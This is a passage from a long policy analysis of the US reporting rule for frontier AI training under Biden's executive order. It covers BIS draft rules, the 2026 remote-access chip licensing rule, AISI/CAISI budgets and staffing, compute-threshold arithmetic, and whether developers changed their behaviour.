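Industry objections probably mattered more for the cloud rule than for the reporting rule, since it would have cost many more companies money. The election works the other way around. Comments on the cloud draft had been closed for 190 days when Americans voted, so the result cannot explain most of that delay. For the reporting rule, the gap was only 25 days. Trump had promised to repeal the order, and after he won, officials had little reason to spend their last 76 days on a regulation to implement it.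 (They did finish the Diffusion Rule, which he also dropped, so this cannot be the whole story.)

On balance, the reporting rule seems to have failed mainly because BIS started late and put export controls first.

### Whether a final rule would have survived

Revoking the order would not have automatically ended a final reporting rule; BIS would have had to repeal it. The rule's legal basis included the DPA and the older executive order that delegated the act's powers to the Commerce Department, and Trump left both in place.

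Even if BIS had finished the reporting rule, the new administration could have stopped enforcing it. BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule 18 months before formally removing most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The reporting rule might have stayed in the regulations just as long without anyone filing a report. Finishing it in the summer of 2024 would have made more difference, because BIS could then have collected at least one or two rounds of quarterly notices.

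### Where the two drafts stand now

Months after Trump revoked the order behind the reporting rule, the Commerce Department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage", as Export Compliance Daily reported that September. The entry looks more like a leftover than a plan to finish the rule. The rule does not appear among the pending, completed or withdrawn items in a summary of the 2026 agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The summary is selective, so the omission does not prove that BIS has withdrawn the draft, but there is no sign that anyone is working on it.

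The revocation removed only part of the legal basis for the cloud customer rule. Trump's 2021 order still supports requiring American providers to identify their customers and the power to restrict customers, and Trump has since extended the national emergency behind it. The requirements for reports on AI training and identity checks by foreign resellers came from Biden's order. The department could therefore finish the parts of the draft based on Trump's order now, but it would need a new instruction from the President for the part that concerned AI.

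It has not done so. The rule is missing from both the 2025 list and the 2026 summary, although the 2025 list leaves out long-term projects. The cloud draft is probably dormant and places no duty on any provider.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS has since used chip licensing to regulate some foreign use of rented computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers data centers serving companies whose parent is headquartered in one of those places.

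This closed an old gap. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that giving someone remote access to computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

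The two rules overlap less than their subjects suggest:

| | Cloud customer rule (draft) | Remote-access rule (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips |
| Which customers matter | All foreign customers | Companies based in China, Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
| What triggers the duty | Opening an account, or training a large model | Supplying computing power above a set limit |
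| What the duty is | Check identities, keep records, report training | Get a license |

The French company training its model in Virginia would have appeared in a report under the cloud customer rule, but the remote-access rule does not cover it. The remote-access rule does cover a Chinese company renting chips from a Malaysian firm. The cloud customer rule would have missed that company unless the Malaysian firm was reselling an American service.

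The new rule also applies to much smaller amounts of computing. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For 8-bit operations, this comes to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{12}}{8} = 1.5 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations per second},$$

about one sixty-seventh of the cluster size in Biden's order. At that speed, a customer would need more than two years to train a model with $10^{26}$ operations. The government can now refuse a license long before a Chinese company has enough rented power to reach the old reporting threshold.

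The remote-access rule is stricter than the cloud draft, but it covers a narrower group and serves a different purpose. Morrison Foerster advises data center operators to review their checks on customers, since the need for a license depends on who those customers are. The license requirement does not replace a general system of customer identification, and the government does not learn from it who is training what. Nor does it affect how an American developer tests its models. The remote-access rule also deleted the export category for model weights, which removed the formal basis for the license requirement that BIS had created in January 2025.

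### What BIS learned without a final rule

BIS still collected some information, even though the drafts failed. FedScoop reported that when BIS announced the reporting rule, it said its "pilot survey" had shown the information to be "vital" for making sure that models were safe, reliable and able to withstand cyberattacks. This alone is not very strong evidence, because an agency asking for a permanent survey is bound to praise the trial.

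The design of the draft is better evidence, because companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only additions and changes. That makes sense only if BIS had received answers it considered usable as a starting point. The survey had also shown that BIS could identify the main developers and get replies from them in weeks, under a statute that some lawyers thought BIS was stretching.

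But the answers described the companies' plans as of about February 2024. In the almost eleven months between the survey deadline and the revocation, no regulation required companies to update their answers. BIS could have sent further surveys, and companies could have volunteered news of their next models, but neither would have given BIS the regular reports that the order called for. With only one full set of answers, officials would have found it hard to tell whether a company's precautions were keeping up with its models.

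## The budgets and staff behind federal oversight

Biden's order gave the Commerce Department a lot of new work on AI but no money to do it. Under the Constitution, only Congress can appropriate money, so a President who tells an agency to test AI models must ask Congress to fund the testers or have the agency take the money from its other work. This problem affected both the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which received the developers' reports, and the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was responsible for understanding the models.

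Nine days after Biden signed the order, Gavoor (2023) wrote in *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that the executive branch was "woefully lacking" in AI expertise. Without many more experts, he wrote, officials would struggle to tell whether companies were complying, and enforcement would more likely be arbitrary.

### What Congress gave the AI Safety Institute

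The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, so the order was in force for most of fiscal year 2024 and the first 16 weeks of fiscal year 2025. The White House sent Congress its 2024 budget months before AISI existed, so it requested no money for the institute. Four senators requested $10 million to fill the gap. According to their letter, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024), NIST would spend the money on extra staff, testing environments and joint research.

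Congress agreed in March 2024, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called the sum a "strong down payment". But NIST got no extra money for it. Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*, shows that NIST took up to $10 million from its existing research budget, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million. Whatever AISI received, some other NIST program lost. (In the same account, Congress more than tripled the money that passes through NIST to outside community projects, from $62.5 million to over $222 million.)

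For 2025, the administration requested an additional $47.7 million and 44 positions for NIST's AI work, on top of $35 million and 28 positions (NIST, *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress*, 2024). These figures cover all of NIST's work on AI, so they set only a rough upper limit on what AISI had. NIST planned to spend more than half of the increase, about $27 million, on grants and research contracts, and less than $6 million on pay and benefits for the new staff.

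Congress never provided the increase. Stopgap laws kept agencies at roughly their 2024 funding level until after Trump revoked the order, and in March 2025 another law extended this to the end of September, according to a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025). AISI received one supplement, a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants more money for the center, says the loan covered 2025 and 2026 together.

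NIST's buildings needed money too. In March 2024 the Washington Post reported a leaky roof, black mold, frequent blackouts and unreliable internet, according to Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*. Szakal put the maintenance backlog at over $1 billion, while Congress had cut the facilities budget from $130 million to $88 million. The backlog mattered mainly because repairs and AISI both needed money from NIST, and because the buildings' condition could have put off researchers choosing between NIST and OpenAI. The mold itself probably did little harm to chatbot testing, which people can do from anywhere with a good connection.

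According to NIST's request, its best-paid new computer scientists would earn about $164,000 a year. Gavoor thought new AI PhDs would generally prefer the $800,000 that private companies could offer, nearly five times as much.

### The bureau that received the reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was much larger than the AI Safety Institute (AISI), but AI reports were a small part of its work. It spent most of its effort on export controls, especially those that keep advanced chips out of China. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) also lists work on rules for technology supply chains and a record number of investigations into whether imports threaten national security.

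BIS was short of money before the order gave it duties involving AI models. In May 2023 Kevin Wolf, a former senior official there, told a House hearing that it needed "at least a doubling" of its budget, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). Congress kept its budget at $191 million in 2024. The White House had asked for $222.4 million, which would have paid for 587 positions, according to Hammond's *Written Testimony for House Committee on Appropriations*.

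For 2025 the White House asked for $223 million. *Eztevez Asks Hill for Funds to Meet Workload*, in the trade newsletter WTTL, compared this with the price of one F-35 fighter jet, about $109 million. House Republicans proposed $36.7 million less than the request, according to WTTL's *Raimondo Defends Commerce Budget on the Hill*. Their proposal would have cut the budget to about $186 million.

| Fiscal year | Body | Requested | Provided |
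|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AISI | $10 million, by four senators | Up to $10 million, from NIST's existing research budget |
| 2024 | BIS | $222.4 million | $191 million |
| 2025 | AISI | Part of a $47.7 million increase for NIST's AI work | No increase, apart from the loan |
| 2025 | BIS | $223 million | No increase |

Very little of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) budget request concerned AI reports. The Commerce Department wanted $65 million for the order as a whole, according to Axios' *Biden tech policy wish list* (2024). BIS's share was $8.8 million, about 4% of its total request, if the figure in Meadowlands Media's *President Biden's Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Strengthens Commerce Department's Goal* is right. The bureau's *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024) has one entry for implementing the order and another for a reduction in industrial studies under the Defense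 Production Act, a category that included the AI survey.

There seems to be no public figure for how many BIS staff handled the companies' answers. BIS got no increase for 2025, so they were most likely existing staff with other duties.

### AISI beside its British counterpart and a training run

AISI had up to $10 million in 2024, and its successor still had $10 million a year in November 2026. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts this at about one-eighth of the budget of the equivalent British institute, which implies about $80 million for the British one. As for the developers, Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. In millions of dollars, the two comparisons are

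$$\frac{10}{80} = 12.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10}{100} = 10\%.$$

AISI's whole annual budget would therefore have paid for at most a tenth of one GPT-4 training run, though testing a model costs far less than training it. Britain's spending is a better comparison because its institute does similar work. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does.

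IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for roughly 28 or 29 people, with nothing left for computing or outside experts. Those employees would have had to cover biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and write the guidance that the order required.

### From AISI to CAISSI

Most senior leaders at BIS took forced "early retirement" in the Trump administration's first two months, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025). The headline of Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) describes the government's security teams as "gutted by DOGE", Trump's cost-cutting office.

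When Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI in June 2025, he shifted its focus toward national security and foreign AI, but its funding hardly changed. For 2026, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI, which tests frontier models, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. IFP puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of the loan.

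IFP thinks a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. Monitoring the field and running tests would take $13.7 million of the larger sum, more than Congress gave CAISI in total. IFP got these numbers by speaking to people at testing organizations, who may tend to think testing deserves more money. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to put the center into law, said it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

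The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027. That money would have to come from a smaller total. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows laboratory funding falling from $843.9 million in 2026 to $729.2 million in the request, and slightly lower still in the House version. In June, a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill, which would authorize funding for the center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to provide the money through a separate appropriation.

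Meanwhile the center's work has grown. Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that expands voluntary government testing of frontier models. In October the company Scale published a benchmark for chemistry risks that it had developed through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (CAISSI is the newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

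Some of the center's troubles have little to do with money. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has stood in since. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its test findings. According to ABC News's report, it had stopped by November, and two former officials said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

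BIS is also still stretched. Jeffrey Kessler (2026), who runs it, told Congress in July that his enforcement officials had more cases than they could handle. He asked for $301 million for enforcement in 2027, up from $122 million, and for 669 positions, up from 299. He justified the request by the need to protect critical technologies through export enforcement, and his justification did not include checking developers' safety tests.

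### Could the government have used what it was told?

These budgets alone do not show that oversight was weak, partly because developers ran and paid for their own tests. The government therefore only had to read the results. When AISI did its own testing, under voluntary agreements, the companies supplied the models and AISI's British counterpart shared the work. The budget described above was enough for AISI to test leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024.

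NIST had predicted worse. Its 2025 budget request said that with the extra money it would evaluate three benchmarks on new AI testbeds in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029, and that without the money it would evaluate none through 2029. Evaluating benchmarks is a narrower measure than testing models, so AISI's tests don't prove the forecast wrong. Still, an agency asking for money has good reason to make the alternative look bleak. According to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024), NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress in May 2024 that the agency was on track to meet all its deadlines under the order, but that further work would be "very, very tough" without more funds for AISI.

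Critics could reply that reports nobody has time to read constrain nobody. That is true, but the number of reports was small. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. If all 15 had reported every quarter, as the draft rule proposed, BIS would have received 60 sets of answers a year. Suppose two officials had each spent a full 40-hour week on every set, and that an official works about 1,800 hours a year. The number of full-time staff needed would have been

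$$\frac{60 \times 2 \times 40}{1{,}800} \approx 2.7.$$

The record gives little support to the idea that reports piled up unread at BIS. The agency has several hundred employees and could assign three to read them, even if it would rather have those people work on chip smuggling. At IFP's rate, the $8.8 million requested for BIS would have paid for about 25 people. BIS also used the answers to its one survey when it wrote the draft rule, so its staff presumably read them.

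Checking the reports was harder because it required scientific expertise and access to the models. AISI had some of the experts, and the Commerce Department could have asked them to review the developers' answers. But its few dozen staff could examine only a few of the large models in depth, and they could not have repeated the tests each time a developer changed something.

The record partly supports the complaint that federal oversight lacked capacity. The government could read what developers told it and test some of their models, but it relied on the companies for most of the evidence. More money would have reduced that dependence but not ended it, because AISI would still have needed developers' permission to test their models.

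The budgets also weaken the case for the licensing that some critics wanted. An agency that only collects reports can fall behind without delaying anyone, but one that has to approve every large model before its release needs enough experts to decide within weeks. With the staff AISI had in 2024, a licensing agency would probably have had to delay safe models or approve some that it had barely examined. Congress would have had to fund licensing as well as pass a new law.

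## Which AI models the reporting threshold covered

Probably no company released a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the order's reporting threshold, while the order was in force. But at least one company was training such a model by the end of 2024, and the order required companies to report planned and ongoing training as well as finished models.

### How to count the operations in a training run

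Most leading developers keep their training compute secret. Outsiders can estimate it if they know the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it learned from. The usual rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as much work, or four more operations, which makes six.

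(The Bureau of Industry and Security counted the same way. According to a note in its draft regulation in the Federal Register, a multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations. Without that note, a developer could have called it one operation and halved its total.)

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

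$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is 38% of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach $10^{26}$ with a model of the same size.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or 3% of the threshold.

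The formula covers only the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct solutions to problems. BIS's draft defined training broadly enough to include this second stage.

It is less clear whether a company would have had to add together the operations used in the two stages. The order's interim threshold applied to a model that "was trained" with more than $10^{26}$ operations, which suggests a total for each model. The draft applied to "any AI model training run" above that number. Suppose a company used $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations in the first stage and $4 \times 10^{25}$ in the second. The total of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ would have put its model over the order's threshold, but the company could have argued that it had carried out two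 separate runs, both under the draft's threshold. BIS could easily have fixed this in a final version.

### What the cluster threshold meant in chips

The standard chip for training large models in 2024 was Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. A cluster at the order's limit of $10^{20}$ operations per second therefore needed

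$$\frac{10^{20}}{9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 101{,}000 \text{ chips.}$$

At 40% of its maximum speed, which is a reasonable figure for a large run, this cluster would reach the model threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{20}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 29 days. The chatbot in the earlier example, at three times the threshold, would take about 87 days instead of the 35 at theoretical maximum speed. That would have given officials nearly three months to ask questions between the start of training and the end.

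The number of chips needed to reach the limit depends on which type of operation is counted, and the order did not specify this. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so someone who counted those operations would reach the limit with about 51,000 chips. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high again for calculations that use sparsity, in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. BIS excluded sparsity from its count but did not specify a number format.

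This mattered for at least one real cluster. In September 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had brought 100,000 H100s online in Memphis. With 16-bit numbers, the cluster's maximum was about $9.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, 1% below the limit. With 8-bit numbers, it was nearly double the limit. (xAI soon added many more chips, so the question did not stay open for long.)

Computing power has practical advantages as a basis for reporting. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that large-scale training is hard to hide, because it often takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, and that the computing power used can be measured and verified. An official could check a developer's figure against the size of its cluster and the length of the run, but has no similarly simple way to check a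 claim that a model is harmless.

### How many companies and models it covered

In September 2024, BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for either models or computing clusters. It also thought the model threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

The range's lower bound of zero is a little odd, because BIS had already surveyed the main developers. BIS may have given a range to avoid revealing confidential answers, or it may have been unsure how to count. The range is also a poor guide to how many companies had to report, because a company that planned a large enough training run could have to report without exceeding any threshold.

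For its statement about models in use, BIS cited a survey of large models by Epoch AI, the research organization that had estimated GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's figures for later models point the same way:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 20% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | February 2024 | About 50% |
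| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 38% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February 2025 | Several times the threshold |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February 2025 | Probably above the threshold |

Grok 3 seems to have been the first publicly released model that clearly passed $10^{26}$ operations, and xAI released it four weeks after Trump revoked the order. No model is publicly known to have passed the threshold before the revocation, but the table cannot rule this out, because most of its figures are estimates and a secret model might have passed earlier.

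At least one model released while the order was in force exceeded the threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters, came out in June 2024. Its developer, the American company EvolutionaryScale, said that training it took about $10^{24}$ operations, ten times the threshold.

The draft regulation was broader than the order in one respect. It required notice of any training run above $10^{26}$ operations, so a company training a very large weather model would have had to notify BIS even if the model had no dangerous abilities. BIS could then have asked about the model and taken no further action. The draft also covered the foreign branches of American companies, so a developer could not have avoided the duty by training in its own data center abroad. It did not mention foreign subsidiaries, which are legally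 separate companies, so it might have been unclear whether a run by a British subsidiary had to be reported.

### The case for a high threshold

The administration had said it wanted the threshold to cover the next generation of models, not existing ones. By that standard, it chose the threshold fairly well. Grok 3 crossed it less than 16 months after Biden signed the order, and GPT-4.5 probably did so ten days later.

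Their developers must also have done much of the training while the order was in force. Musk announced on 3 January 2025 that xAI had finished the first stage of Grok 3's training, so the order covered the company's work even though no customer had used the model.

BIS may not have heard about Grok 3. If it had not sent xAI a survey, xAI probably had no legal duty to report the model. In this case, the unfinished regulation was a bigger problem than the threshold.

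A lower threshold would have covered more models from the start. At $10^{25}$ operations, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, the order would have covered GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B. The government would have had test results for models that millions of people were already using. Not having those results seems a real loss, although the companies had published some safety information about these models. The added burden on companies would also have been modest, since they mostly had to answer questions.

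Defenders can also point out that the order let the Commerce Department change the threshold. BIS wrote that it expected to update its technical conditions as the technology advanced, but it seems to have expected to raise the threshold. When explaining why the regulation would not burden small businesses, BIS said that updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time", and only a higher threshold would have that effect. BIS was preparing for a future in which many companies could afford $10^{26}$ operations, and it did not discuss the possibility that the best models would need fewer.

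### Frontier models below the line

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which put them below the order's reporting threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes this information to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan wrote that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

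The total includes the second stage of training. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) cited a Twitter clarification of this in *backslashN's Shortform* and quoted Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than $10^{26}$.

If the order had still been in force in 2026 with the same threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report these models individually. If the company in the earlier example had used $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations to build a chatbot that could give amateurs the same help with a biological weapon, it could have kept the test results to itself.

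The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than $10^{26}$ operations. This was an outsider's guess, and he admitted that his earlier estimate for another group of Claude models had probably been too high. If he is right, the old threshold would have covered Anthropic's best models but missed somewhat weaker ones, some of which were at the frontier when they came out.

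### Why fewer operations were enough

Better algorithms explain much of this. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. A developer can choose better training data, for example, or design a model that learns more from each token. The effect on a fixed threshold is easy to calculate. Nesov guessed that the methods developed in 2026 were worth about three times as much computing. A model that previously took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations would then take

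$$\frac{3 \times 10^{26}}{3} = 10^{26},$$

which is no longer above the threshold. If a similar improvement came every year (an assumption for the sake of illustration), the Commerce Department would have had to cut the threshold to about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ after two years just to keep covering models of the same ability.

The second stage of training has also become more productive. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as in the two years before, with the acceleration starting around April 2024. The paper notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with more reinforcement learning. Both are plausible causes, though the timing does not prove that either contributed. Reinforcement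 learning counts toward training compute, so it can help a developer stay below the threshold only if it adds more ability per operation than the first stage does.

Computing done after training does not count toward the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or $8.1 \times 10^{11}$ operations, to produce each token. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations. If the same model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much computing and may be much better, but the training compute stays the same.

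DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. R1 scored close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests, even though training V3 had taken about 3% of the computation set as the reporting threshold. The order would not have applied to a Chinese developer training in China, but an American company could have built a similar model without having to report it to BIS.

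Training compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a developer with better algorithms can use them to build an even stronger model with the same chips. The threshold would probably have kept identifying most of the important companies, but it became worse at showing which of their models were important.

### Did companies stay just under the line?

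A threshold gives companies a reason to stop just below it. Sastry and colleagues list incentives for evasion among the problems with governing AI through computing power. A company planning $1.01 \times 10^{26}$ operations, for example, could have stayed under the threshold by cutting its run by 2%, with little effect on the model.

Cutting computing to avoid reporting would have been a bad trade for a company that wanted a much larger model. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100, the 29-day run described above would cost about $140 million. Few developers would give up two-thirds of their planned computing to save about $67,000 a year in paperwork, unless they wanted to hide a test result.

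There appears to be no public evidence that any company kept a model below the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to avoid the order. xAI trained a model well above the threshold, and OpenAI probably did too, when neither could be certain that the order would end. Llama 3.1 405B was not close to the threshold. The evidence is limited, though, because developers keep their compute figures secret. If outsiders have overestimated the training compute of Claude models, they could also have missed a cluster of models at 95% of the threshold.

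Saving money is a simpler explanation for Anthropic's smaller models than avoiding oversight. A California law reuses the figure of $10^{26}$, according to the National Law Review, so the company could still have a reason to stay below it. But many of the models were well below that figure, and a company trying to avoid the threshold would be expected to get as close to it as possible. Anthropic has also reportedly drafted a federal bill with a threshold of $10^{25}$, ten times lower, which a company keeping its models small to avoid oversight would be unlikely to propose.

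### Other ways to draw the line

The bill shows why simply lowering the threshold is difficult. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, objected in October 2026 that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point that it would cover more companies over time. At the H100 price assumed above, $10^{25}$ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and newer chips make the same run cheaper. But his objection is much stronger against expensive duties than against a short report, because a startup could file the number of operations and a few test results without much trouble.

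California's law includes useful criteria for comparing the alternatives. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether others can verify it. Training compute does well on all three, although outsiders need the company's records to verify it precisely.

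An alternative is to require companies to report any model that tests show can do something dangerous, whatever its size. This would come closest to telling the government what it wants to know. It would also cover the small specialized models that Sastry and colleagues identify as a weakness of rules based on computing power. But companies can't test a model before it exists, so the rule would not cover their plans for new models unless they had to predict the test results. It would also depend on tests that the companies mostly ran themselves.

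METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A threshold based on a test score would need frequent replacement as models outgrew the test. The order was meant to combine the two approaches, with a definition based on danger and a temporary threshold based on computing, but the computing threshold almost alone determined which models were covered.

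In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies measure progress by how well their models predict text after the first stage of training. This measure is called pretraining loss or perplexity, and a lower figure is better. Companies would agree on limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The measure would account for better algorithms, which achieve a lower loss with the same number of operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought it was an improvement on measuring computing alone for this reason.

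But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which has become an important source of new abilities. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures. He values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Regulators would also need every company to measure loss on the same text and to keep that text out of the training data.

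A rule could instead require every company that spends more than a set amount on AI development to report on all its leading models. Officials could check spending against company accounts, and a company would know in advance that it had to report. This rule would have covered Anthropic's efficient models in 2026. It would miss a small company with a very good algorithm, and a large firm might dispute which of its costs count as AI development. California's $500 million revenue test does not extend coverage to efficient models, because companies must meet it in addition to the computing threshold, so fewer of them face the law's strictest duties.

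Total computing is another way to measure a company's size. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing that a company uses to improve its models' capabilities. They want to slow development, which goes far beyond reporting, but their approach would also work as a trigger for reports. A company could not avoid it by splitting one training run into two or by shifting computing from the final model to experiments. Deciding what to count is difficult. Westover and Sheffield note that counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but they want to exclude work such as safety research. When in doubt, they would rather count an activity wrongly than miss real capabilities work.

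For the narrow purpose of Biden's order, a company-level trigger looks better than any single threshold for models. The government could have used spending or total computing to decide which companies to survey, then asked each one about its most capable models, including the small ones. BIS might not have had the authority to make this change alone, because Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to set "technical conditions" for models and clusters, and a company's spending is not obviously one. Biden could have solved that by amending one sentence of the order, since Section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not limit surveys to companies with large models.

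## Whether developers behaved differently while the order was in force

No company, official or former official appears to have said publicly that the reporting duty changed a developer's decision. The companies answered the government's questions. While the order was in force, some also published safety policies and let government scientists try their models before release. It is hard to tell how much of this, if any, they did because of the order.

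### What would count as an effect

The duty had an effect if a developer did something because of it that the developer would not otherwise have done. For the company in the earlier example, whose chatbot helps amateurs with biological weapons, an effect could have been any of these:

- It tested the chatbot on amateurs only because BIS was going to ask about such tests.
- It postponed the release so that it could report a repaired model.
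- It moved the model's weights to a better protected system because it had to describe its security to the government.
- It changed the size or date of a training run.

Sending BIS the results of a test that a company had already run would not count as a change in behavior. The government would know more, but the company would have built and released the same chatbot.

The duty to report could have changed companies' behavior before they filed any report, though not always for the better. A company that expected questions might have prepared for them, or it might have skipped a test to avoid having to report a bad result.

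### Why an effect would be hard to see

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers confidential unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who knew that a report had led a company to delay a model could not lawfully have published the details. But the section did not stop companies from talking about their own decisions. Their silence is only slight evidence against a large effect, because few companies want to advertise that they nearly released something dangerous.

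Even voluntary tests did not always become public. NIST completed a study in which testers attacked several AI systems, but never published it. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said releasing such work had been "very difficult" under Biden too.

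The small number of companies is another problem. BIS thought that at most 15 exceeded the thresholds, and these probably included most of the leading American developers. No similar group of American companies was outside the duty, so there is no comparison group.

The order was also only one of several pressures on developers at the time:

| Date | Pressure | What it meant for developers |
|---|---|---|
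| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Test models, share information about risks, protect weights and publish reports |
| November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, England | Cooperate with governments on testing models before release |
| May 2024 | Summit in Seoul | Publish a framework for managing severe risks |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Prepare for duties on large models that would start a year later |
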